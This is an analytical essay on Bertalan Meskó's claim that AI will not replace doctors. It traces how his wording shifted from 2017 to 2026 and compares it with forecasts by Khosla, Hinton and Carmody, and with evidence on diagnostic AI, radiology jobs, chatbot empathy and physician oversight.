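# Bertalan Meskó on Why AI Will Not Replace Doctors

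## Who Bertalan Meskó is and what he claims

Bertalan Meskó is a Hungarian physician, author and speaker who works under the name The Medical Futurist. He is best known for arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) will not replace doctors, but that doctors who use AI will replace doctors who do not. He has argued versions of this since the 2010s, most prominently in an article that gives five reasons why AI will not replace doctors. He revised the article in November 2026.

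Meskó comes from Debrecen and is a private professor at Semmelweis, the medical school in Budapest, according to the European Patent Office's profile *Bertalan Meskó*. In an interview on his own website, *A 100-Year-Old Martian In An Exoskeleton* (2019), he said he earned a medical degree and then a PhD in genomics, found genetic research too narrow, and invented a profession for himself in 2012. He now directs The Medical Futurist Institute. Hernandez (2026) reported in *Beyond Prediction* that Meskó has also edited a journal issue on "medical futures studies", which means using structured methods such as scenario analysis to explore where medicine might go.

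Meskó sees a futurist's job as making people think about which future they want, not as prediction. In the 2019 interview, he called it nonsense to expect futurists to say in how many years something will happen. His sentence about AI and doctors doesn't fit this view well, because it uses "will" twice. In each version of the sentence, he may be forecasting something or urging it.

Meskó's living depends partly on the audience the sentence addresses. In 2019 he described a business with no clients and no advertising on its site. Free articles and videos for about half a million people a day formed the base, and his own keynote speaking, with more than sixty flights a year, was at the top. He also sells a bundle of thirteen e-books, *All The Books of The Medical Futurist*, for at least $129, with titles for doctors, policy makers, investors and the drug industry. It is convenient for someone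 who teaches a subject to tell people that their jobs are safe if they learn it. This is a reason to want evidence from other sources, though hardly a reason to think the message false. The best-known forecaster on the other side was a technology investor, who may also have had an interest in the outcome.

### The forecasts he was answering

That investor was Vinod Khosla, co-founder of Sun Microsystems and founder of Khosla Ventures. On 28 August 2012 he gave the keynote at the Health Innovation Summit in San Francisco and, as HIT Consultant (2012) reported, said that technology would replace 80 per cent of doctors. Three days later Davis Liu, a primary care doctor who was in the audience, published an account, *Vinod Khosla* (2012), that put the same figure in its headline and quoted Khosla's remark that health care is "like witchcraft". According to The New Atlantis, the reasoning was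 that physicians are biased and fallible and use too little data, while a computer could model the thousands of metabolic pathways in the body and how they affect one another.

Khosla did not always make the same forecast. Later, at the mHealth Summit in Washington, his figure was 80 per cent of the *functions* of a typical doctor, according to Citeline's *Machines Can Replace 80% Of What Doctors Do*. A profession that hands four fifths of its tasks to machines might shrink, or it might keep its numbers and use the time to treat patients it now turns away. Meskó's position contradicts the forecast about doctors but could be compatible with the one about functions.

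The other forecaster was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI. In *The Impact Of Digital Health Technologies On The Future Of Medical Specialties* (2025), Meskó quotes Hinton as saying in late 2016 that it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", because software would very soon read images better than people do. Hinton gave a *New Yorker* writer a timeline of five years, and compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down. Radiologists were still working when the five years ended. Hinton was forecasting how well software would read images, and Meskó rejects the further conclusion that hospitals would then need no radiologists.

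On the same 2025 page, Meskó gives Khosla's deadline as ten to fifteen years from 2012 and says that Khosla "was not right". Fifteen years from 2012 is 2027, so the verdict was slightly early, though in May 2025 nobody could point to a country where machines had displaced anything close to 80 per cent of doctors. Meskó's own sentence is much harder to prove wrong because it has neither a number, as Khosla's prediction did, nor a date, as Hinton's did.

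### The wording from 2017 to 2025

Meskó rewrites pages on his website without changing their titles or addresses, so a quotation can safely be attributed only to the date on its page. One early text, *Artificial Intelligence is the Stethoscope of the 21st Century*, which Meskó dated 18 July 2017, has remained unchanged. In it, he wrote that colleagues kept asking him after talks whether AI might replace them and whether algorithms could become better at diagnosis. He answered, "Both will happen but not the way they imagine it."

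Taken alone, that is close to the opposite of the position he is known for. In the sentences after it, he explains that AI would take over some tasks, such as keeping up with research, paperwork and note-taking, giving doctors more time for patients in a job "distinctly different" from the old one. So AI would replace the job as doctors knew it, but doctors would remain. The article contains nothing yet about doctors who use AI displacing those who don't.

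Meskó used chess to argue for keeping people involved. He reported that in a 2014 tournament that allowed mixed teams, computers playing alone won 42 games and "centaurs", humans playing with a computer's help, won 53. He concluded that a human with technology is the best combination. One tournament is weak evidence for a claim about medicine. The human's contribution also depends on how strong the machine is, and machines have improved since 2014.

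Later in 2017 Meskó wrote that physicians who use AI might replace those who do not. He made the claim more firmly in *Will artificial intelligence solve the human resource crisis in healthcare?* (2018), written with two colleagues at Semmelweis, Hetényi and Győrffy. The paper is about the shortage of health workers, which they put at about 17.4 million worldwide. They wrote that AI "is not meant to replace caregivers", but that those who use it "will probably replace those who don't".

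"Not meant to" describes a purpose, and a technology can do what nobody meant it to do, so the first half of the sentence was not yet a forecast. Meskó and colleagues offered the second half as "our stand" in both the abstract and the closing lines, without data on hiring or dismissal to support it. In the same paper, they also made a claim that points toward replacement, writing that in about twenty years half of all jobs will be outdated or unnecessary, "and healthcare is not an exception".

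Two years later, *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* (Meskó and Görög, 2020) presented the sentence as advice for working doctors. It called the sentence "a general rule of thumb" that "we might be able to assume", which drops the "probably" of 2018 but is at least as cautious. In this paper the first half of the sentence is a forecast, because Meskó and Görög wrote that the core of the profession "is and still will be" human touch and empathy.

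On a page dated 9 May 2025, Meskó dropped this caution. He now "strongly" believed that technologies won't replace physicians, but that physicians who use technologies will replace those who don't. He had also widened the claim from AI to technologies in general, and the same page mentions robotics, virtual reality and telemedicine. The wider claim is safer but less interesting, because a doctor who refused every digital tool would have trouble finding a job in many hospitals whatever happened with AI.

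The early versions of the claim concerned narrow AI. Both the 2018 paper and the 2020 guide use three levels taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: narrow AI, which does a single task well; general AI, which reasons about as broadly as a person; and superintelligence, which outdoes the best humans at everything. In 2018 Meskó and colleagues expected medicine to use narrow AI over the following decade. Their examples were image readers and IBM's Watson, a system that suggested cancer treatments. Large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022 and do not fit the description of narrow AI. Meskó was far less reassuring about general AI. In the 2019 interview he said that humanity would feel inferior to it in many respects, and that once it could answer every question in his daily work he would "have to look for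 a new place".

### Who said it first

Meskó shares the line with Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, and probably neither man coined it. On 27 November 2017, at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in Chicago, Langlotz quoted Hinton's coyote comparison and asked whether AI would ever replace radiologists. He answered no, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't", according to Stanford AIMI's *RSNA 2017*. Meskó and colleagues submitted their paper twelve weeks later, on 18 February 2018. The paper does not cite Langlotz, and since Meskó had already published a tentative version of the line in 2017, the dates don't show that either man borrowed from the other.

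The pattern did not start in medicine. In the World Bank post *Will technology replace teachers?*, Michael Trucano, who worked on technology in schools, wrote that technology will not replace teachers, but that "teachers who use technology will replace those who do not". The post describes a 2014 lecture by the journalist Walter Isaacson as recent, which puts it some years before either medical version. The sentence works equally well for teachers and radiologists, so nothing in its form depends on what doctors do. It may express a sound general view of technology and work, or it may just be well phrased.

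Langlotz at least gave reasons specific to radiology. When magnetic resonance imaging arrived, people said the pictures were so clear that nobody would need a radiologist, but radiologists learned the physics and became the ones who could tell disease from a flaw in the image. According to RSNA's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, Langlotz added in a 2019 editorial, which ends on the same line about radiologists, that they also recognise uncommon diseases that an algorithm for common chest conditions would not cover. Another argument is weaker. It relies on a graph from the Chicago talk in which the number of bank tellers rose along with the number of cash machines, but a cash machine does only part of a teller's work, so the graph is evidence only about machines that take over part of a job.

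### Two forecasts and a judgment

Meskó's position has three parts, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that AI will not replace doctors, a forecast about the profession that employment figures can count against. The second is that doctors who use AI will replace doctors who do not, a forecast about competition within the profession. A randomised trial, which assigns participants to groups by chance, can establish that doctors with AI diagnose better than doctors without it, but not that anyone lost a job as a result.

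The remaining part, that doctors should stay in charge, is a judgment about what ought to happen. The European Patent Office's profile quotes Meskó on the duty to use AI's benefits "without losing control, especially in medicine and healthcare". In the 2019 interview, he similarly describes a consultation in which the software picks out the two most relevant studies and supplies the laboratory and genetic results, and the doctor decides together with the patient.

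If a hospital's ten radiologists all learn to use the same software and all keep their jobs, the first claim holds and the second fails, because nobody has replaced anybody. If the hospital instead lets the software report most scans alone and keeps only the two radiologists who work best with it, the second claim holds, because the remaining jobs went to AI users, but the first fails for the other eight. Neither outcome settles whether a doctor should check each scan. However many radiologists kept their jobs, the case for leaving doctors in charge would be weak if the software alone harmed fewer patients than the software with a doctor overseeing it, but doctors should stay in charge if it harmed more.

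The two hospitals also differ in how they use the machine. In augmentation, AI helps a doctor do a task and the doctor remains responsible for the result. In automation, AI does the task without a doctor checking it each time. The same device can be used either way. Meskó and Görög describe a heart monitor worn with a watch whose software looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In one study, the software alone caught 93 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 94 per cent of normal readings. When a medical professional reviewed the reading, the share of cases caught rose to 99 per cent. Meskó and Görög don't say what share of normal readings were correctly cleared after review, so the review may also have increased false alarms.

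A doctor's review of a machine's answer helps only if the doctor actually checks it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough, and deskilling, the loss of a skill by people who let a machine exercise it for them, can both undermine that review. The doctor could then be in charge on paper while the software in effect made the decision, and augmentation would differ from automation mainly in who takes the blame.

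Meskó bases his hopes for doctors less on their checking machines than on the art of medicine, the part of care that draws on judgment, attention and empathy as well as scientific knowledge. He devoted a 2019 essay to it, *The Real Era of the Art of Medicine Begins with Artificial Intelligence*. In their 2020 guide, Meskó and Görög argued that the debate should be about how to improve that art with AI, not whether AI will take it away.

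## Why Meskó says AI cannot take over a doctor's work

*5 Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Won't Replace Physicians*, which has circulated since 2018, makes the fullest case for Meskó's first claim, that AI will not replace doctors. Its reasons are that machines cannot replace empathy, that doctors do not work in a linear way, that complex technology needs competent professionals, that there will always be tasks algorithms and robots cannot complete, and that medicine was never a contest between technology and humans. The middle three are about ability, so we can check them against what machines have become able to do since. Meskó has done some of this checking himself, and his August 2025 text differs a good deal from the November 2026 version that replaced it.

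### Two versions of one article

In The Medical Futurist's text of 11 August 2025, published more than two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, Meskó retold an episode of the American television drama *House M.D.* to show that diagnosis is not a linear process. In the episode, doctors trace a boy's poisoning to insecticide on unwashed jeans. On the need for competent professionals, Meskó wrote that the human brain handles complex analysis so well that nobody should bother building an AI to take it over. In November 2026 he kept the episode but removed both the conclusion he had drawn from it and the argument about the brain.

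| Subject | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening promise | AI won't replace doctors, "and it never will" | Physicians "will remain essential", even as AI takes over more tasks |
| The *House* case | "No algorithm could have made such a diagnosis" | AI systems "have already demonstrated some of these capabilities" |
| Building an AI to do the doctor's job | "far-fetched and not worth it" | The aim should not be "blanket predictions about what AI can never do" |
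| A robot or algorithm taking a doctor's place | "there will never be a situation" where this happens | Unchanged |
| Interpreting problems that involve the psyche | "will always remain a human territory" | Unchanged |
| The Heimlich manoeuvre | AI "will never be able to do" it | Unchanged |

Meskó also added an "Editorial clarification", which describes the article as an argument for keeping physicians central to healthcare and "not a claim that AI can never perform a particular clinical task". The note does more than clarify, because in August 2025 he did make that claim about the *House* diagnosis, and he still makes it about the Heimlich manoeuvre. He now warns against blanket predictions, but in the next paragraph he predicts that no robot or algorithm could interpret problems involving the psyche.

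Meskó revised some passages thoroughly and missed others. In 2025 he credited an algorithm with cutting deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by nearly 30 per cent. He now writes more carefully that a programme at Duke Health "was associated with" a 31 per cent reduction in three hospitals. But he still says the investor Kai-Fu Lee has another three years to be proved right. Lee predicted in April 2017 that robots would probably replace half of all jobs within a decade, so by November 2026 he had about five months left. Meskó may therefore have kept the sentence that no robot or algorithm will ever take a doctor's place because he believes it, or he may have overlooked it. It is fair to hold him to it while it stands, but he has withdrawn much of the support he used to give it.

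### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

In Meskó's telling, the television doctors found the insecticide on the boy's jeans by accident, after trying one treatment after another, each of which made him worse. The case was hard because no test result contained the decisive fact and nobody had thought to ask about the boy's clothes. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* that measured whether software asks such questions.

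Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The diagnostician, either a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model with the whole case file answers, but reveals only what the diagnostician specifically requests. If the file lacks a test, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the diagnostician was on the wrong track. A second model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

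Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors who confer. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diseases, another picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. Most earlier medical AI took in all the symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead revises its hypotheses after each answer, which is close to what Meskó means by a non-linear method.

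One of the 2025 cases closely resembles the *House* episode. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had secretly drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, settled on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. The total cost was $3,431. In the first round, the panel raised the possibility that the patient had swallowed something on the ward, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

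In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of the very hard journal cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right on 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent respectively. The emergency set consisted of 325 admission records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Without textbooks and internet searches, the doctors solved only 22 per cent of the journal cases, according to the Korean journalist Park Jeong-min (2026).

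The simulation leaves out much of the work a doctor does to gather information before reasoning about a case. The diagnostician types questions and reads answers in clinical language, so nobody has to notice a rash or suspect that a patient is lying. The boy in the *House* episode could not have told anyone about the insecticide, because he did not know about it. Nori and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not measure false alarms, because all the journal patients were ill. The emergency records probably have the same limitation, since a hospital had already decided to admit those patients. A family doctor spends much of the day working out which people need treatment.

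The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage, because hospitals normally send cases this difficult to specialists or teams. Park attributes this objection to the technology site TechCrunch. Nori and colleagues themselves wrote that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of such cases.

Evidence from outside Microsoft is mixed but mostly favours AI. In another *Science* study, OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases (epocrates, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks*, 2026). But Arya Rao of Harvard and colleagues found that language models are much better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the diseases a doctor should consider, according to HealthDay (2026). Drawing up that list is the open-ended part of the work, so this finding gives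 Meskó's second reason some support, though MAI-DxO assigns one of its five doctors to this job.

Meskó was right to withdraw the line that no algorithm could have solved the *House* case. The Microsoft study does not refute the narrower argument that someone has to examine a real patient and decide what is worth reporting, because it did not test that argument. Microsoft has begun research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that may test it.

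### Experts and the Heimlich manoeuvre

Meskó's claim that an AI doctor is "not worth it" was an economic one, and it was weak even in 2025. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the model at about 15 cents a case, and largely ignored it because the tests cost so much more. Developing the model costs far more than running it, but the developer can spread that cost over every patient.

Finally, Meskó argues that sophisticated tools need people who understand them. Wu gives a better reason for this in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), which is that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. In *Five Ideas That Help Make Sense of AI in Medicine* (7 October 2026), Meskó instead compared AI to an MRI scanner, which doctors trust without knowing all the physics because it has been validated and they know its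 limits. The comparison is imperfect because a scanner produces a picture for a doctor to interpret, while AI, as Wu points out, has begun to do the interpreting. Even if Wu is right, medicine could need fewer experts to oversee the machines than it employs now.

Meskó's example of work that will always need humans is the Heimlich manoeuvre, a set of abdominal thrusts that clears a choking person's airway. This is an odd choice, because first-aid courses teach it to the general public. Even if no machine ever learns it, that would not make doctors any harder to replace than bystanders. The manoeuvre also requires arms, so the prediction is more about robots than about AI. In the same passage, Meskó makes the more defensible point that humans will be faster, more reliable or cheaper at some tasks, which could be true even if machines were able to do everything.

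Meskó does want software to take over as much of a doctor's administrative work as possible. He notes that the average American doctor spends 8.7 hours a week on it, about one working day.

### Tasks and professions

By October 2026 Meskó was basing his case less on what machines cannot do. In *Five Ideas* he argued that AI will replace tasks, not professions, and that people who ask whether it will replace radiologists or pathologists are "usually using the wrong unit of analysis". A physician's work consists of dozens of tasks, such as documenting visits, talking to patients, interpreting images, performing procedures and deciding under uncertainty. In his view, AI will automate some of these, assist with others and leave some mostly to humans for a long time. It will also create new tasks, since someone has to supervise and evaluate it.

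Radiology is a good specialty to test this on because Hinton picked it. When a patient needs a kidney scan, somebody first has to decide what kind would help, and a technologist has to take it. AI can now move the scan up the queue if it looks urgent, mark abnormalities, measure a tumour and in some cases draft an interpretation, according to Wu. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, a radiologist named Potretzke helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). She still has to judge whether the result makes sense for the patient. Other radiologists do a different kind of work, using live images to guide procedures.

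The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience for Hinton's forecast, drew up a similar list with his co-authors in the book *Prediction Machines*. They expected humans to keep five roles in medical imaging: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overruling the machine, perhaps because of information unavailable to it. Interpreting the output and training the machines exist as roles only because of AI, which fits Meskó's point about new tasks. Meskó's "never" is a stronger claim than the economists' prediction that humans would keep these roles "at least in the short and medium term".

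Counting tasks does not settle how many a job can lose before it becomes a different job. If software did everything up to the draft report, a radiologist would lose much of the daily work but still make the decisions, and most people would still call that person a radiologist. If the radiologist only checked a sample of finished reports, the job would be closer to quality inspection, whatever its title. Meskó accepted as early as 2017 that doctors would end up with a "distinctly different" job. He can therefore say the profession has survived in almost any outcome where someone with a medical degree is still involved.

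Replacing tasks can also eliminate jobs without abolishing a profession. Suppose a hospital has ten radiologists, and software cuts the time they spend on each scan by 40 per cent. Six radiologists can now do the work of ten, so all ten stay fully occupied only if the hospital performs two thirds more scans. Whether radiologists keep their jobs therefore depends on the demand for scans as well as on the software.

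### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

Demand for radiologists in the United States has so far been strong. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists grew by about 10 per cent in ten years, and that "we actually have a huge shortage". Fortune also reported that their average pay was $571,000 in 2025. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400. It also cites an American College of Radiology forecast that the national supply of radiologists will rise by another 26 per cent over thirty years. The national growth of 10 per cent is a better guide than Mayo's growth, because Mayo is a famous hospital that can attract staff from elsewhere.

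The shortage extends to other jobs in imaging. In November 2026, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones reported in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but don't read the images, so the figure is evidence of demand for scans and only indirectly of demand for radiologists.

All of this supports the first claim, but less strongly than it may seem. Training a radiologist takes many years, so the number of working radiologists responds slowly to changes in demand. A shortage also makes replacement hard to see, because when hospitals cannot hire enough radiologists, software can do the missing radiologists' work without anyone losing a job. For most of the decade hospitals had only narrow image readers, so the employment figures for 2016 to 2026 mainly test those and are little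 evidence about systems like MAI-DxO.

Hinton's forecast was slightly more cautious than the famous quotation. After saying that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, he added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already", as a young doctor recalled in The New Republic. Those ten years have now passed too. The same doctor knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions, so the forecasts may have slightly worsened the current shortage of radiologists, which is itself evidence that the forecasts were wrong.

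In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as The Decoder quoted him. His view of radiology has moved close to Meskó's, though he still believes that software is overtaking people at reading images.

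### Carmody's case for replacement

Bryan Carmody, an American paediatrician, argued the opposite in July 2025 in *Will AI Replace Doctors?*, a post on his blog, The Sheriff of Sodium. He thinks AI will replace doctors, and finds the conclusion as disturbing as his readers do. He argues first that existing language models can already make many medical decisions. Second, the companies that build them have a financial reason to replace doctors rather than just help them, because the most money is in doctors' professional fees, which he puts at about 1.5 per cent of the American economy. Third, the companies have the money and political influence to loosen the rules that restrict them, and can use the shortage of doctors to argue for doing so. He asks "how good does the bot have to be?" if the alternative is no doctor.

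Meskó's second, third and fourth reasons are replies to the argument from ability, and he has since conceded much of that argument. Carmody cited MAI-DxO in July 2025, a few weeks before Meskó wrote that no algorithm could have made the *House* diagnosis. Carmody overstated the result by writing that the system "already outperforms physicians on diagnostic reasoning" without mentioning that the cases were simulated. But the later studies have supported Carmody's position more than the one Meskó held in August 2025.

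Meskó's only reply about money was that an AI doctor was not worth building, and he has deleted it. The five reasons don't address political power. His more recent writing even supports one of Carmody's premises. In *Five Ideas* he argues that health systems will have to adopt AI because the world will be short of 11 million health workers by 2030. He expects AI to help overstretched doctors, while Carmody expects companies to use the same shortage to get permission to do without them.

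Carmody's argument also has gaps. A machine that can make many medical decisions may still be unable to do the whole job, as the radiologists' example shows. A company that wants doctors' fees may fail to get them, because doctors also have political influence and patients may object. If there really are too few doctors, machines could treat many people before any doctor became unnecessary. Carmody's forecast, like Meskó's, has no date.

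## Empathy, the art of medicine and who makes the decision

Even if companies build software that can make most medical decisions, patients may still want a person to make them. Meskó made a similar argument before ChatGPT, in his 2019 essay on the art of medicine.

### The stethoscope and AlphaGo

Meskó begins with the physician William Osler's remark that medicine is "an art, based on science". The art takes attention, time and empathy, but awkward electronic records, administration and pressure from insurers leave doctors little chance to practise it. As in his 2017 article, he expects AI to take over the paperwork and give doctors more time for patients. Doctors would explain technical data, guide patients through digital tools and advise them on their choices, and would no longer be the ultimate source of medical knowledge or decide on treatment alone.

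This argument is weak where it assumes that the time AI saves will go to patients. In the same essay, Meskó calls technology a major contributor to doctors' burnout, so earlier software evidently did not free up their time. If AI saves each doctor an hour a day, a hospital can also fill that hour with more appointments. Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026), in *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, trace much of the political enthusiasm for medical AI to the hope of cutting costs. They agree with Meskó that AI tends to take over technical work and leave the relationship with the patient to humans, but they think the benefit depends partly on how the freed time is used.

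Meskó's less familiar argument is about treatments that nobody understands. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Meskó says the developers let the program play millions of games against itself and told it only which outcomes they wanted, so human thinking did not limit it. He imagines a similar algorithm finding a cure that no doctor can explain. Doctors would then have to work out why it works, and the art of medicine would lie in "understanding how algorithms got to a conclusion".

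Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can easily play it millions of times. Nobody can treat the same patient a million times, and a simulated patient is only as accurate as the biology in the simulation. Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody can fully explain, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, and the people looking for the explanation are mostly researchers. Earlier in the essay Meskó used "art" to mean attention and empathy. Here he uses it to mean something close to laboratory science, which is a separate skill that an excellent, empathetic doctor could lack.

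Meskó ends by calling AI the stethoscope of the twenty-first century, a comparison he had used since 2017. The first stethoscope took decades to spread because doctors were reluctant to use it. He insists that AI and other digital technologies will be tools "in the hands of physicians and not the other way around". That is a fair description of software that writes up a consultation, but it does not fit his AlphaGo example, in which the algorithm has found the cure and the doctor is trying to catch up.

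### Whether software can replace empathy

"Empathy cannot be replaced" is the first of Meskó's five reasons why AI won't replace physicians. He describes compassion as a process of building trust by listening to someone, paying attention to their needs, expressing understanding, and responding so that they know they were understood. He says people today would not trust an algorithm to make a life-altering decision, or perhaps even to decide whether they should take a painkiller, and that they need a doctor to hold their hand when they hear a life-changing diagnosis.

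There are three separate questions about a reply: whether it seems empathetic to the reader, whether the reader trusts it, and whether its writer cares what happens to the reader. Researchers have often tested the first and sometimes the second, but no rating of a reply can show whether its writer cares.

Chatbots are very good at seeming empathetic in writing. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies comparing the empathy of chatbots and clinicians, and in 13 of them raters judged the AI significantly more empathetic. The average advantage was about two points on a ten-point scale. All the comparisons used text, and most raters were not the patients who had asked the questions. Only one study used a validated empathy questionnaire, and in that study ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher than neurologists on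 a scale from 10 to 50. Length may explain some of the advantage. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs.

Actual patients seem to agree with the other raters. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which 64 patients rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT 4.18 and physicians 2.70 on a five-point scale for empathy.

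Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, also tested whether people rate a reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. They used 65 questions from a medical forum on Reddit, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 American adults read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The researchers told some participants the truth about who wrote the reply and misled the rest.

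| Who wrote the reply | Who raters thought wrote it | Empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 |

People preferred to think that a doctor had written to them, which gives Meskó some support. But the text affected the empathy scores about three times as much as the supposed author did, and people trusted an openly labelled chatbot more than a real doctor. The experiment does not settle Meskó's point about life-altering decisions, because it is easier to trust a paragraph than a decision about one's own life. The groups who thought they were reading a chatbot's text were also half the size of the others, possibly because Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the supposed author. That exclusion could have skewed the results.

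The largest difference in wording was that the doctors' replies seemed rushed. This fits Meskó's 2019 view that empathy takes time, but software is available for as long as the patient wants.

It is harder to say how much caring matters. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 plan for a review of the research. Requiring AI to *feel* something as well holds it to a stricter standard than doctors. Meskó's own definition is close to the usual one, so chatbots already meet much of it in writing. His case would be stronger if he relied on what caring leads doctors to do over the years. The internist Jeffrey Linder makes this case in Kolata's *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) when he says, "You get to know patients over time," which a rating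 of a single reply cannot measure.

AI can also help doctors with empathy, much as Meskó hoped. Kolata describes how Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, rehearses with a chatbot before talking to dying patients about feeding tubes. The chatbot plays the doctor first, and then they swap roles. Chen finds this uncomfortable because the chatbot is so good at it.

### Lantos's opposite division of labour

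John Lantos, an American paediatrician and bioethicist, thinks AI may take over the part of medicine that Meskó reserves for doctors. His 2026 post *Humans for technique, chatbots for understanding*, based on a talk at Oxford, describes how he learned that he had repeated runs of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. He consulted many cardiologists, who offered a pacemaker, a defibrillator or medication without making clear which was right for him. He also asked ChatGPT to explain his prognosis first as an optimist and then as a pessimist. It answered first that many such patients live for decades, then that his odds of surviving ten years were well below average. He could ask follow-up questions and request citations at his own pace.

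Lantos found the AI more helpful than the doctors for understanding his situation, while the doctors were excellent at procedures. He concludes that if his experience is typical, AI will be "both the brains and the heart" of medicine, and "Doctors will insert the stents." He answers the complaint that AI is impersonal by pointing out that the rest of the health care system is impersonal too.

He is one patient, and an unusual one, because as a physician he knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer. A frightened patient without that training might ask only for the optimist. Still, Meskó's example of the Heimlich manoeuvre, a physical task, fits Lantos's division of labour better than it fits Meskó's.

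### Checking a machine that nobody fully understands

For Meskó, keeping humans in charge means that doctors check AI's answers and remain responsible for what happens. In the 2019 essay he wrote that doctors should compare AI's outputs with their best clinical judgment, because systems will sometimes be wrong and someone has to step in. In his November 2026 revision he still asks who remains "clinically accountable", but he also accepts that some decisions can be safely automated.

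Meskó has changed his mind more about how far doctors need to understand AI. In 2019 he expected them to work out how the algorithm reached its answer. In October 2026 he compared AI with MRI scanners and did not require doctors to understand the technology in detail. He asked for validation, known limits, regulatory oversight and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. The two positions are compatible only if researchers look for the explanation while other doctors rely on validation, but Meskó does not divide the work this way.

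The later position is more realistic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably protect doctors from a machine's mistakes and sometimes make them trust a wrong answer more. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. That is a problem for both of Meskó's positions. A cure that nobody understands would be among the hardest answers to check, and validation shows how often a system is right but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

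### Four futures for diagnosis

In *Four Futures For AI In Medical Diagnostics*, Meskó (2026) sorted possible futures by how strong the evidence is that diagnostic AI works and how much doctors trust it.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | *AI-Augmented Diagnostics*: AI is a routine part of diagnosis, and doctors remain responsible | *The Human Bottleneck*: AI works, but doctors don't use it |
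| **Weak evidence** | *Premature Overreliance*: doctors depend on AI before anyone knows how well it works in ordinary hospitals | *The AI Flop*: AI brings extra work and false alerts, and doctors grow sceptical |

Meskó thinks the Human Bottleneck may be closest to the present, because evidence alone has often failed to get doctors to adopt a technology. Doctors may not understand how a system reaches its conclusions, may worry about being sued, or may have had bad experiences with earlier software. Using AI may also conflict with what they were taught about professional responsibility. He offers this as an impression and cites no measurements of trust.

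The scheme treats diagnostic AI as one thing, though doctors may trust a chatbot too much and an image reader too little. It also matters when they trust it, because a doctor whose trust is moderate on average may still make poor decisions by ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice.

### Overseers who are less accurate than the machine

In his November 2026 revision, Meskó cites a trial in which AI alone was right in 90 per cent of selected cases, while doctors using AI were right in 82 to 85 per cent. Results like this make it doubtful that a doctor's check always improves the outcome.

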